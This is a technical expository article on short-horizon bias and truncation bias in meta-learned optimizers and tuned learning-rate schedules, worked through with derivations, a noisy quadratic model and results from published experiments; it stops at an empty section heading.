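# Short-horizon bias and truncation effects in meta-learned optimizers

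## How an optimizer is trained and what gets cut short

Neural networks are trained in many small steps. At each step, a loss function measures the network's error on a batch of data, the gradient of that loss gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and an optimizer uses the gradient to update the network's weights. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, scaled by a number called the learning rate. A rate that is too small wastes computation, and one that is too large makes the loss fluctuate or diverge, so for large networks practitioners usually vary the rate over the run according to a schedule.

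People mostly find good learning rates by trial and error. Researchers have long tried to automate this by treating it as an optimization problem. The procedure is to run the optimizer on sample problems, record the loss it reaches, adjust the settings, and repeat. The settings may be a single learning rate, a schedule, or the weights of a small neural network that takes gradients as input and outputs weight updates. Such a network is called a learned optimizer, and the search for its weights is a form of meta-learning.

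The search takes a lot of compute because it needs many training runs, and a full run can take tens of thousands of steps. Researchers therefore shorten some part of the process, and the resulting optimizer tends to be greedy, bringing the loss down quickly but then doing badly over a run of realistic length. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this effect short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Several quite different kinds of shortening can produce it, and telling them apart takes a little calculus.

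### Two loops

Take the plainest case, choosing the learning rate $\alpha$ of gradient descent. The inner loop is ordinary training. It starts from weights $w_0$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla \ell(w_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the inner problem. The outer loop adjusts $\alpha$, which is here the only meta-parameter. For that it needs a score, the meta-objective, and a common choice is the sum of the inner losses over $T$ steps:

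$$L(\alpha) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(w_t).$$

The number $T$ is the horizon. Each $w_t$ is the result of $t$ updates that all used $\alpha$, so $L$ depends on $\alpha$ and has a derivative with respect to it. This derivative is the meta-gradient, and the outer loop uses it for gradient descent.

Designers usually want a low loss at the end of training, but in the sum a high loss at step 10 counts as much as a high loss at step $T$. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, began with the final loss but gave it up for practical reasons, because scoring only the last step means that a stretch from the middle of a run yields no training signal. They noted that the change alters the objective. The change isn't mathematically necessary. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs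 with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, point out that one can also write the final loss as a sum, by adding up the differences between successive losses.

### Looking one step ahead

With $T = 1$ the meta-gradient takes one line. The new weights are $w_1 = w_0 - \alpha g_0$, so $dw_1/d\alpha = -g_0$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\ell(w_1)}{d\alpha} = g_1 \cdot \frac{dw_1}{d\alpha} = -\,g_1 \cdot g_0 .$$

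The derivative of the loss after a step with respect to that step's learning rate is minus the inner product of the new gradient and the previous one. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step stopped short of the lowest point along its line, and a larger rate would have done better. If they point in opposing directions, the step overshot that point. For the one-dimensional loss $\ell(w) = \tfrac12 w^2$ with $w_0 = 1$, a rate of 0.1 gives $w_1 = 0.9$ and a derivative of $-0.9$, so the outer loop raises the rate. A rate of 1.5 gives $w_1 = -0.5$ and a derivative of $+0.5$, so the outer loop lowers it.

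This formula can be used almost directly as an algorithm. In *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017) update the learning rate at every training step by adding a small multiple of the inner product of the last two gradients. This adds one dot product and one stored copy of a gradient. The rule assumes that the best rate changes little from one step to the next, because it uses information about the last step to correct the coming one. Baydin and colleagues credit the method to a largely neglected 1998 paper by Almeida and colleagues. It remains in use, for example in *Online Architecture Search for Compressed Sensing based on Hypergradient Descent* (2026), which restates the same inner product and the same low overhead.

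In experiments by Baydin and colleagues, the rule reliably brought the performance of badly chosen initial learning rates closer to that of a tuned one. But they derived the rule by explicitly looking for the rate that minimizes the expected loss at the next iteration, without considering later iterations.

### Following the learning rate through a whole run

Over more steps, a change in $\alpha$ acts on the weights twice. It changes the length of the current step, and it also changes where all the earlier steps have led. Differentiating the inner update gives

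$$\frac{dw_{t+1}}{d\alpha} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{dw_t}{d\alpha} - g_t ,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around $w_t$. The factor $I - \alpha H_t$ determines how much of an earlier displacement of the weights survives one more step of descent. Applying the recursion from the start of the run yields the formula that Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, use for the same example:

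$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\alpha} = -\,g_T \cdot \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Bigg( \prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \alpha H_j) \Bigg) g_i .$$

Each step of the run contributes one term. Term $i$ is the learning rate's effect at step $i$, carried forward through all later steps. With $T = 1$, only $-g_1 \cdot g_0$ remains.

A computer evaluates this by treating the $T$ inner steps as one long computation, called an unroll, and backpropagating through it. It starts at the last loss and works back step by step, as ordinary training works back through the layers of a network. The backward pass needs the intermediate states, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the unroll. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) estimated that if the weights take up about a gigabyte and training updates them tens of thousands of times, the stored history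 comes to tens of terabytes. Storing only some of the states and recomputing the others saves memory but takes more computation, and they judged that even this would need too much memory for large networks.

Computing time is the other constraint. A full unroll gives a single meta-gradient and hence a single outer update, and Wu and colleagues put the number of updates that outer training can require in the thousands. With 5,000 updates on runs of 10,000 steps, the outer loop gets through 50 million inner steps to choose one learning rate. Learned optimizers can need far more updates. Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, trained theirs for at least 40 million, spread over 1,000 workers, on problems that they deliberately kept small. (Long unrolls also tend to produce exploding meta-gradients, since the formula multiplies so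 many factors together, so money alone doesn't solve the problem.)

### Truncated backpropagation

The standard remedy is truncated backpropagation through time, which comes from recurrent neural networks, where long sequences cause the same difficulty. It cuts the run into segments of $K$ steps, with $K$ much smaller than $T$. The inner run continues across segments without restarting, but the backward pass stops at the start of the current segment and treats the weights there as constants. In the notation of *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), where $u$ is the segment length, segment $j$ (counting from zero) covers steps $ju$ to $(j+1)u - 1$, and the outer loop updates the meta-parameters once per segment. Memory and computation per update scale with $K$ instead of $T$.

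For a loss in the last segment, truncation keeps only the terms in the formula above that come from that segment's own steps. It drops the learning rate's effect on the weights through earlier steps. In the one-dimensional example, with $\ell(w) = \tfrac12 w^2$, $w_0 = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the derivative of the loss after four steps is about $-1.91$, and each step contributes a quarter of it. With segments of two steps, the truncated value is about $-0.96$.

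Here the truncated meta-gradient still has the right sign, so the outer loop moves $\alpha$ in the right direction, only more slowly. But in a noisy problem with many dimensions, the deleted terms can have the opposite sign from the ones that remain, and the truncated meta-gradient can then point the wrong way.

The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average over many repetitions and the true value. Its variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. Averaging a meta-gradient over more sample problems reduces its variance but not its bias. Truncated backpropagation produces a biased meta-gradient. Persistent evolution strategies, which Vicol and colleagues introduced, keeps the short segments and removes that bias.

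When the outer loop changes $\alpha$ in the middle of a run, it also causes a smaller error. The current weights still depend partly on older values of $\alpha$, so the score for the new value is slightly off. Vicol and colleagues call this hysteresis and note that it stays mild if the outer steps are small enough.

### Early systems

Objections to one-step lookahead are older than deep learning. In 1999, Nicol Schraudolph introduced stochastic meta-descent, which adapts a separate learning rate for every weight during training. *Online Independent Component Analysis With Local Learning Rate Adaptation*, by Schraudolph and Giannakopoulos, argued that the usual rules count only a rate's immediate effect on the next weights, although changing the rate also affects later updates. Their method carries a running trace of those effects forward through training. A forgetting factor $\lambda$ between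 0 and 1 acts as a soft horizon by discounting older effects. At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step effect remains, while at the 0.999 used in their experiment, an effect is discounted to about 37 per cent after 1,000 updates. Others worked backwards through the run instead. Domke (2012) differentiated through an inner optimization that was cut off after a fixed number of iterations. Maclaurin and colleagues differentiated through entire training runs by reversing gradient descent exactly, which cut the memory requirement by a factor of 200 at a typical momentum setting. Their runs were only 100 steps long, and they fitted a separate learning rate for each group of weights at each step, 800 in total.

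Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the update rule with a recurrent network. On small quadratic problems and a small classifier of handwritten digits, each inner run lasted 100 steps, and they unrolled the optimizer for 20 steps at a time. For a task that restyles images, each run lasted 128 steps, unrolled 32 at a time. They also dropped second derivatives from the backward pass, a further approximation beyond truncation. In the learning-rate example, this amounts to replacing every factor $I - \alpha H_j$ with the identity. The digit optimizer still beat hand-designed methods when run for 200 steps, which is twice its training length but a tiny fraction of a normal training run. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the loss rises dramatically when this optimizer runs for much longer.

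### Three ways a horizon becomes short

That optimizer combined a short run with an even shorter unroll, so its failure on long runs doesn't by itself show which of the two was the cause. Vicol and colleagues use "truncation bias" and "short-horizon bias" interchangeably. Metz and colleagues are more careful, noting that their own experiments use many truncations of a long run, while Wu and colleagues used a single shortened unroll.

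Suppose first that the meta-objective itself covers only a short run. The outer loop scores $\alpha$ on the loss after 100 steps, although the designers will train for 50,000. Even if the meta-gradient is exact and the outer loop finds the true minimum, the rate that is best for 100 steps need not be good for 50,000. A better gradient estimator cannot fix this. The remedy is a longer horizon or a score that corrects for what the short run leaves out. More thorough outer optimization can even make the result worse. Grosse (2022), who co-wrote the short-horizon paper, warns in the lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization* that some papers report success with this kind of tuning only because the meta-objective was not optimized well enough.

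Truncation is a different error from a short horizon, because it biases the estimate of the meta-objective's gradient even when the objective covers all $T$ steps. For a single learning rate, a grid search can distinguish the two. The search runs each of twenty values of $\alpha$ for the full $T$ steps and keeps the one with the lowest meta-objective. It uses no meta-gradients, so truncation can't affect it. If it finds a much better rate than the outer loop did, the truncated gradient was probably at fault. If the problem were a short horizon, the search would settle on the same bad rate. Longer segments or an unbiased gradient estimator can address truncation without changing the objective.

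Wichrowska and colleagues wanted an optimizer that would hold up in long runs, so they drew the lengths of its meta-training runs at random from long-tailed distributions. The number of unrolls per run was 1 plus an exponential draw with a scale of 50, and the number of steps per unroll was 50 plus an exponential draw with a scale of 200. Runs therefore averaged about 12,750 steps, but half of them had 36 unrolls or fewer. Even the long runs provided less training signal than their length suggests, because the practice problems were so small that the optimizer often solved them almost exactly early on, after which the score carried little information. In a later version, the team added noise to the weights to keep the optimizer from finishing the problems.

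"Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize" describes an optimizer that trained two large image classifiers stably for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps and then stopped making progress. Those step counts are close to the run lengths used in meta-training, but the classifiers also differed from the practice problems in size and kind, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. If run length was the cause, the optimizer failed to generalize, because late in a long run it receives inputs that were rare or absent in meta-training and its weights were never fitted to them. Meta-training on more long runs, or on practice problems that stay unsolved for longer, would fix this, but a more accurate meta-gradient on the same runs would not. This problem overlaps with that of a short meta-objective, since a score averaged over mostly short runs also favors short-term progress.

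The problem does not arise in few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples. The model takes only a few steps on each task, so meta-training can unroll all of them and score the model over the same number of steps it will take in use. Wu and colleagues' definition of the problem excludes this setting.

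## A noisy quadratic where the greedy learning rate can be computed

On a simple enough problem, exact formulas can replace the outer loop and its estimates, so if a tuned learning rate does badly, the horizon must be the cause. Wu and colleagues analyzed short-horizon bias on such a problem before they found the same pattern in networks. They took the problem from *No More Pesky Learning Rates* (Schaul, Zhang and LeCun, 2012), which used it to derive a learning rate that would need no tuning.

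### The model

The loss is a bowl whose lowest point moves a little with every batch of data:

$$\hat\ell(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i h_i\,(w_i - c_i)^2 .$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, large where the bowl is steep and small where it is flat, and $c_i$ is the position of the minimum of the current batch's loss in that direction. Each step draws a new $c_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$, so the true minimum is at zero, but each batch pulls the weights toward a slightly different point. Averaged over batches, the loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i(w_i^2 + \sigma_i^2)$. The $\sigma_i^2$ part doesn't depend on the weights, so it is simpler to drop it and track only the excess loss, $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i w_i^2$.

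The formula has no terms that mix directions. This doesn't restrict the curvature, since gradient descent behaves the same in rotated coordinates, but it does require the noise to have the same principal directions as the curvature. Wu and colleagues call this assumption nontrivial and defend it with a heuristic argument that the covariance of the gradients is close to the Hessian. The model also assumes that the curvature is the same everywhere and for every batch, and that the noise is as large near the minimum as far from it. Every batch is fresh, so overfitting can't occur.

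Wu and colleagues justify using a quadratic as a stand-in for a neural network by pointing to second-order optimizers, which repeatedly minimize a quadratic approximation of the loss and can fit deep networks in orders of magnitude fewer updates than stochastic gradient descent. If handling the quadratic part well saves that many updates, much of the difficulty of training probably lies there. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) measured the gradient covariance and found that it matched the Hessian closely in a convolutional network and moderately well in a transformer.

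### The greedy rate

In direction $i$, the gradient on one batch is $h_i(w_i - c_i)$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha h_i)\,w_i + \alpha h_i c_i .$$

Let $A_i$ be the expected value of $w_i^2$, the expected squared distance from the optimum. To update it, square the right-hand side and average. The cross term vanishes because $c_i$ has mean zero and is independent of $w_i$, which leaves

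$$A_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2 .$$

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the noise the step adds. Tracking one number per direction gives the exact expected loss of any schedule without simulating random draws.

The excess loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i A_i$. The greedy learning rate minimizes its value after the next step. Inserting the recurrence and setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

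$$-\sum_i h_i^2 A_i + \alpha \sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)} .$$

Schaul and colleagues derived this rate for weights at a known position and called it "especially useful if the problem is badly conditioned", meaning that curvature differs a lot between directions. Wu and colleagues found that it fails on exactly these problems when the gradients are noisy. The reason may lie in the denominator, where curvature is cubed. A direction with 100 times the curvature of another counts a million times as much there for the same distance and noise.

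### Two directions

Consider a problem with one steep and one flat direction, where $h = (100, 1)$, $\sigma^2 = (0.01, 1)$ and the starting values are $A = (0.01, 1)$. Each direction contributes 0.5 to the excess loss, which starts at 1.0. The greedy rate for the first step is $101/20{,}002$, or about 0.005. It would be almost the same for the steep direction alone, but 0.5 for the flat direction alone. The first step reduces the excess loss to about 0.75, and nearly all of the reduction is in the steep direction.

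The table gives the excess loss under the greedy rate, recomputed at every step, and under three constant rates. In the last column, each run continues for 20 more steps at a rate of 0.001.

| Learning rate | After 20 steps | After 200 steps | After 200 steps, then 20 at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.004 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

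The ranking after 20 steps is the exact reverse of the ranking at the end.

Splitting the loss by direction shows why. At a learning rate of 0.01, $\alpha h$ equals 1 in the steep direction, so every step lands on the current batch's minimum in that direction. The error there comes entirely from batch noise and contributes 0.5 to the loss however long the run is, while the flat direction's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.011. At a rate of 0.001, the steep direction's contribution quickly settles at 0.026, but the flat direction still contributes 0.335 after 200 steps.

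Twenty small steps clear the noise out of the steep direction, where the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.033 in the run that used 0.01. They barely reduce the loss in the flat direction, which goes from 0.335 to 0.322 in the other run. Scoring at step 200 therefore penalizes the larger rate for noise that is easy to remove, and this penalty hides the slow progress in the flat direction. In *Closing Thoughts*, a lecture on the same model, Grosse (2021) describes progress in low-curvature directions as invisible to anyone who measures the loss only over a short period.

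A constant rate of about 0.004 gives the lowest loss at step 200, so even a perfect search with a 200-step horizon would choose it. Once the decay is added, that choice ends with nearly three times the loss of a rate of 0.01. Scoring each rate after the 20 small steps would have avoided the mistake. Wu and colleagues plotted a similar comparison in 1,000 dimensions. Small rates gave lower loss after a number of steps at a fixed rate, but larger rates gave lower loss after a further 50 steps of exponential decay. The two sets of curves had little obvious relation to each other.

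The greedy schedule does even worse than a learning rate of 0.001. As the error in the steep direction shrinks, noise makes up more of what the next step would change, so the formula gives a smaller rate. By step 200 the rate is about 0.0002, and halving the remaining distance in the flat direction at that rate would take more than 3,000 steps.

### A thousand directions

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used a 1,000-dimensional quadratic with a spread of curvatures known to be hard for gradient methods. They set $\sigma_i^2 = 1/h_i$, as in the example above, and adjusted both the learning rate and momentum, the fraction of the previous update that an optimizer carries into the next one. They compared the greedy choice of both settings at each step with the best fixed pair and with a full schedule fitted by gradient descent to minimize the expected loss at step 250.

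The fitted schedule ended at a loss of 4.25, the fixed pair at 42.19 and the greedy schedule at 63.86. (These are evidently excess losses, since the noise floor alone is 500 in this setup.) Looking only one step ahead therefore gave a final loss fifteen times that of the fitted schedule, and did worse than keeping both settings fixed for the whole run. The fitted schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss fell significantly in the 50 flattest directions but hardly at all in the 50 steepest. Then the rate began to decay and the total loss dropped sharply. The greedy schedule cut both settings very early, and the loss in the flat directions barely changed after that.

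Wu and colleagues capped the learning rate in the fitted schedule so that the loss in every direction stayed at or below its starting value. Without the cap, the fitting procedure found schedules that let the loss grow enormous temporarily, which they rejected as unstable on any realistic problem. The two-direction example shows how such a schedule can work. A rate of 0.5 roughly halves the flat error in one step and multiplies the steep error by 49. In a perfect quadratic, one later step at 0.01 erases the steep error completely, whatever its size, but a real network would have left the region where the quadratic describes it long before that. The figure of 4.25 therefore comes from a local search under a restriction that the quadratic itself doesn't require. The restriction can only have raised that figure, so it doesn't weaken the comparison with the greedy schedule.

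### When greed is optimal

Wu and colleagues identify two situations in which the greedy schedule cannot be beaten.

One is a problem with a single direction. After a greedy step in one dimension, the recurrence simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{A_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

so every step adds the same amount to $1/A$, much as each new measurement adds to the precision of an average. To see that no other schedule does better, look at the recurrence for an arbitrary rate. Whatever rates come later, a smaller $A$ now never leads to a larger $A$ afterwards. The final loss depends on nothing else, so minimizing $A$ at every step also minimizes it at the end. Wu and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step.

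With two directions the argument fails, because the current loss no longer determines how the loss can change afterwards. In the table, the run at 0.01 has a higher loss at step 200 than the run at 0.001 but is in a far better position. The one-dimensional result still holds if all directions have the same curvature, even if their noise differs, because the loss then depends only on the sum of the $A_i$, and that sum follows a one-dimensional recurrence.

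Choosing the learning rate greedily is also optimal on a quadratic without noise, provided that the momentum is chosen greedily too. James Martens and Roger Grosse observed in 2015 that greedy choices of both settings reproduce the conjugate gradient method, which at each step finds the lowest loss that any combination of the gradients so far can reach. Every schedule of learning rates and momenta produces such a combination, so none can have a lower loss than the greedy one at any step. When Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment without noise, the greedy and fitted schedules coincided, and both were nearly flat.

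The paper's conclusion omits the condition about momentum and refers only to the greedy learning rate. Without momentum, that rate can be short-sighted even when there is no noise. In a noiseless version of the two-direction example, plain gradient descent reaches the minimum exactly with a step at 0.01 followed by a step at 1, since the first removes the steep error and the second the flat one. The greedy first rate is 0.0101, which leaves a loss of 0.49000 instead of 0.49005. But it also leaves a little steep error, which a step at 1 would multiply by 99. The greedy second rate is therefore only about 0.5, and a loss of 0.24 remains.

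### Preconditioning as a cure

These two exceptions gave Wu and colleagues some hope that short horizons could be made safe. If the damage requires both unequal curvature and noise, removing either one might be enough. They left open whether existing algorithms could remove either one.

A preconditioner rescales the gradient so that the curvature looks more even. A perfect one gives each direction a step in proportion to $1/h_i$. In the two-direction example this makes the problem one-dimensional, and the greedy schedule then reaches an excess loss of about 0.005 after 220 steps, far below anything in the table. Zhang and colleagues studied weaker preconditioners on the same noisy quadratic, dividing the gradient by the curvature raised to a power $p$ between 0 and 1. If the curvature in the steepest direction is $\kappa$ times that in the flattest, the ratio after preconditioning is $\kappa^{1-p}$.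 Their model network had $\kappa = 10{,}000$, so a preconditioner with $p = \tfrac12$ would still leave a ratio of 100, the same as in the example where the greedy schedule did so badly. They also found that, at a fixed learning rate, stronger preconditioning speeds up convergence but raises the level of noise at which the loss settles.

Some early evidence supports preconditioning as a cure. Schaul and colleagues tested a version of their method that gives each weight its own greedy rate, which is a form of preconditioning. They report that their methods matched gradient descent with systematically tuned settings across their benchmarks. We would expect this in the quadratic model if each weight corresponds to one direction of curvature. In real networks, the directions of high and low curvature generally mix many weights, so per-weight rates only partly even out the curvature. Zhang and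 colleagues confirmed several of the model's predictions about preconditioned optimizers in experiments on five network architectures. But they tuned every optimizer on the number of steps it took to reach a target, so they didn't test a short horizon.

Grosse points out that rescaling a preconditioner is equivalent to changing the learning rate, as is adjusting some of the constants in common optimizers. He expects short-horizon bias in any meta-optimizer that can represent a learning rate, even implicitly. A learned optimizer that chooses its own preconditioner could therefore shrink all its steps, as the greedy schedule does.

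### Large batches as a cure

Averaging the gradient over a batch $B$ times as large divides every $\sigma_i^2$ by $B$. In the two-direction example, a hundredfold batch lowers the greedy schedule's loss after 220 steps from 0.44 to about 0.065, but a constant rate of 0.01 reaches 0.011 with the same batches.

The batch size at which noise stops mattering varies enormously. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) reports critical batch sizes, beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns, from 20 for a small image model to over 10 million. Noise can also change considerably within one run, so a batch that is large enough early on may be too small later. Zhang and colleagues found in the quadratic model that, for batches well beyond the critical size, the best schedule was no better than a fixed learning rate. Short-horizon tuning of a schedule might therefore be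 safe with such batches, but there is little to gain from it. With small batches, optimized schedules helped considerably, and they looked much like the one that Wu and colleagues had fitted, with a high rate for most of the run and then a roughly exponential decay.

Noise that fades during training doesn't remove the bias either. *The High Line* (Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes high-dimensional linear regression with one new random example per step and error-free labels. The gradient noise comes only from the choice of example, and it goes to zero as the weights approach the solution. The paper proves that the greedy rate, which lowers the expected loss most at each step, can still converge arbitrarily more slowly than the best fixed rate. In the paper's formulas, if half of the curvatures are 100 and half are 1, the best fixed rate is about 0.02, while the greedy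 rate settles between 0.0002 and 0.0004. Convergence is slower by roughly the same factor of 50 to 100.

In the closest test on real networks, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024, *Stepping on the Edge*) trained several architectures on full batches, which removes batch noise. They compared tuned constant learning rates with two classical automatic rules. One was a line search, which accepts a rate only if the loss falls sufficiently, and the other chose the greedy rate for a local quadratic approximation. Both rules worked well on linear models. On deep networks, they made better individual steps than the constant rate but performed worse over the full run, and their learning rates fell by about three orders of magnitude.

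In this case the quadratic model leaves out the cause, because it treats curvature as fixed. In a deep network the largest curvature, or sharpness, tends to rise during training. With a constant rate $\alpha$ it rises until it reaches about $2/\alpha$. Beyond that value, steps in the direction of largest curvature land farther from the minimum than they started. The weights then oscillate in that direction, which pushes the sharpness back down. Roulet and colleagues found that the greedy rule and the line search keep the rate just below the level at which this oscillation starts, so the sharpness isn't pushed back down. As it rises, the rules set smaller rates, which let it rise further.

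Their alternative was to double the greedy rate. By the quadratic approximation, a step of that length makes no progress because it lands on the opposite side of the bowl at the same loss. Over full-batch training runs, however, the doubled rate always beat the greedy rate and usually matched or beat a tuned constant rate. The comparison included RMSProp, which rescales each weight's gradient, so exact gradients and a simple preconditioner were not enough to make the greedy rate reliable. The earlier *On the Interplay Between Stepsize Tuning and Progressive Sharpening* (2023) reports good full-batch results for another automatic rule, Polyak steps, which set the rate from the gap between the current loss and its lowest possible value and don't require the loss to fall at every step.

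These experiments don't fully settle whether Wu and colleagues' hope was justified, because the rules optimize only one step ahead and adjust only the learning rate, whereas the guarantee for noiseless quadratics covers learning rate and momentum chosen together. But the results do count against the idea that larger batches make greedy tuning steadily safer. With mini-batches, Roulet and colleagues found some batch sizes at which the greedy rate beat the doubled one. They attribute this partly to sharpness rising more slowly under noisy gradients, and partly to a greedy rule tending to give a larger rate on a mini-batch than on the full data.

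## Learning-rate schedules tuned on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues tested whether the pattern from the quadratic also appears in neural networks, using two standard image-classification benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). To make sure that any failure came from the meta-objective and not from a poor search, they gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical in ordinary use. They also avoided truncation. Because they tuned only two settings, they could carry the derivative $dw_t/d\alpha$ forward through the run using the recursion from the first section, which needs no stored history. Their meta-gradients were therefore unbiased, which isolated the effect of the horizon.

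### A decay schedule fitted offline

The first experiment trained a network with two layers of 100 hidden units on MNIST. The learning rate followed the schedule

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/K)^{\beta}},$$

with $K$ fixed at 5,000 and momentum at 0.9. The outer loop tuned the initial rate $\alpha_0$ and the exponent $\beta$, which determines how quickly the rate decays. It took 5,000 meta-steps, each based on a complete run, and the horizon was 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. Runs started from a network that had already trained for 50 steps, because training behaves differently at the very beginning.

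Wu and colleagues also mapped the meta-objective by sampling 2,500 random settings. On these maps, the outer loop appeared to reach the global minimum from several starting points. At 20,000 steps it had trouble optimizing, which they mention only in a footnote. But they took the schedules for their final comparison from the maps, so the result can't be explained by that trouble or by any error in a meta-gradient.

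The best $\beta$ was more than two orders of magnitude larger for the 100-step horizon than for the 20,000-step one. When Wu and colleagues ran all four schedules for 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned on 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned on 20,000. The differences in test error were less drastic. The 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained, and the 1,000-step schedule still gave noticeably worse test error than the two longer ones. (Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, its training loss can fall by further orders of magnitude with little effect on its predictions, so the ratio of losses overstates the practical damage.)

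Much of the gap in $\beta$ could come from the formula. Over 100 steps, $1 + t/K$ grows only from 1 to 1.02, so halving the learning rate in that time takes a $\beta$ of about 35. Over 20,000 steps it grows to 5, and a $\beta$ of 0.43 is enough. Two searches that each halved the rate over their own horizon would pick exponents that differ by a factor of about 80. If a run with $\beta = 35$ continued past its 100-step horizon to step 20,000, the rate would be 24 orders of magnitude below its initial value, and training would have stopped long before then.

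Vicol and colleagues later retuned a schedule of this kind to test persistent evolution strategies.

### Adjusting the rate during training

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues adapted the learning rate and momentum while the network trained. After every 10 ordinary steps, they simulated 5 steps ahead from the current weights and used the resulting meta-gradient to update both settings. They repeated this 100 times before training continued, so they ran 50 simulated steps for every real one. They tested this on a small MNIST network and on a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers. After 25,000 steps they stopped adapting and trained for another 25,000 with an exponentially decaying rate. For comparison, they trained the same networks with a fixed rate and momentum tuned by hand.

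The adapted learning rates quickly fell to very small values, and long-run progress was slow. This happened for all of the widely varying starting values, so an unlucky initial setting can't be the cause. The outer loop was evidently minimizing its five-step objective well, and that objective favored tiny rates. The greedy schedule on the noisy quadratic behaves the same way.

### Looking ahead on a single batch

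Because noise drives the learning rate down, Wu and colleagues tried removing it from the lookahead by using one mini-batch for all five simulated steps. The adapted rates then became very large, and training was unstable.

The quadratic model explains the reversal. On a single batch, the minimum in direction $i$ stays at $c_i$ for the whole lookahead, so moving toward $c_i$ always reduces the measured loss. But $c_i$ is mostly noise once the weights are close to the true minimum, and the next batch will have a different one. With one step of lookahead, fresh batches give the greedy rate from the previous section, and a repeated batch gives a larger one:

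$$\alpha_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{same}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)} .$$

The only change is the extra $\sigma_i^2$ in the numerator of $\alpha_{\text{same}}$, which is there because fitting the batch's noise counts as progress. In one dimension, $\alpha_{\text{fresh}}$ shrinks toward zero as the weights approach the minimum, while $\alpha_{\text{same}}$ stays at $1/h$.

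The error gets worse with a longer lookahead. At the start of the two-direction example from the previous section, the best constant rate for five steps is about 0.0026 with fresh batches and 0.016 with a single repeated batch. On the repeated batch, the larger rate overshoots in the steep direction, but the overshoot shrinks over the five steps, and the flat direction benefits. In real training, every step brings new noise, which at a rate of 0.016 would hold the steep direction's excess loss at about 1.9, nearly twice the starting loss of the whole problem.

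In a network, curvature also differs between batches. *Stochastic Gradient Methods with Online Scaling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with two kinds of batch. Near zero, the loss on one kind is $\tfrac12 w^2$ for positive $w$ and zero for negative $w$, and the loss on the other is its mirror image. From $w = 1$, a learning rate of 2 on the first kind of batch moves the weight to $-1$, where that batch's loss is at its minimum of zero, so the rate stays at 2. But the average loss over both kinds is the same at $-1$ as at 1, and the weight jumps between these two points forever. Both kinds of batch have a minimum at $w = 0$, so the failure doesn't require noise at the solution.

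### Hypergradient descent

Despite these results, greedy adaptation has a record of success. The best-known example is Baydin and colleagues' hypergradient descent, which updates the learning rate using the inner product of successive gradients. The two gradients come from different batches, so the rule doesn't reward fitting one batch's noise. On the noisy quadratic, the expected inner product is zero exactly at the greedy rate, so the rule pushes $\alpha$ toward that rate, which is too small because of short-horizon bias.

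A rule that changes the learning rate slowly can spend an entire run far from the greedy rate, although Wu and colleagues warn against relying on weak meta-optimization. Baydin and colleagues also propose a multiplicative version of their rule, which changes the rate by a percentage proportional to the cosine of the angle between successive gradients. In their example the constant is 0.02, so the rate can change by at most 2 per cent per step. When batch noise dominates, successive gradients are nearly perpendicular and the change is much smaller. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, updated the rate 100 times for every 10 training steps.

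The experiments also tested the rule on correcting badly chosen initial rates, which a greedy rule can do well. On MNIST, Baydin and colleagues started from rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-1}$ and compared each run with one that kept its initial rate. A rate of $10^{-6}$ is too small for almost any horizon, so raising it helps both the next step and the full run. The rule improved on badly chosen initial rates with both plain gradient descent and Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient. These gains are useful when nobody has tuned the rate, but they don't show that the rule would find a good schedule for a long run.

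### What the convergence guarantees assume

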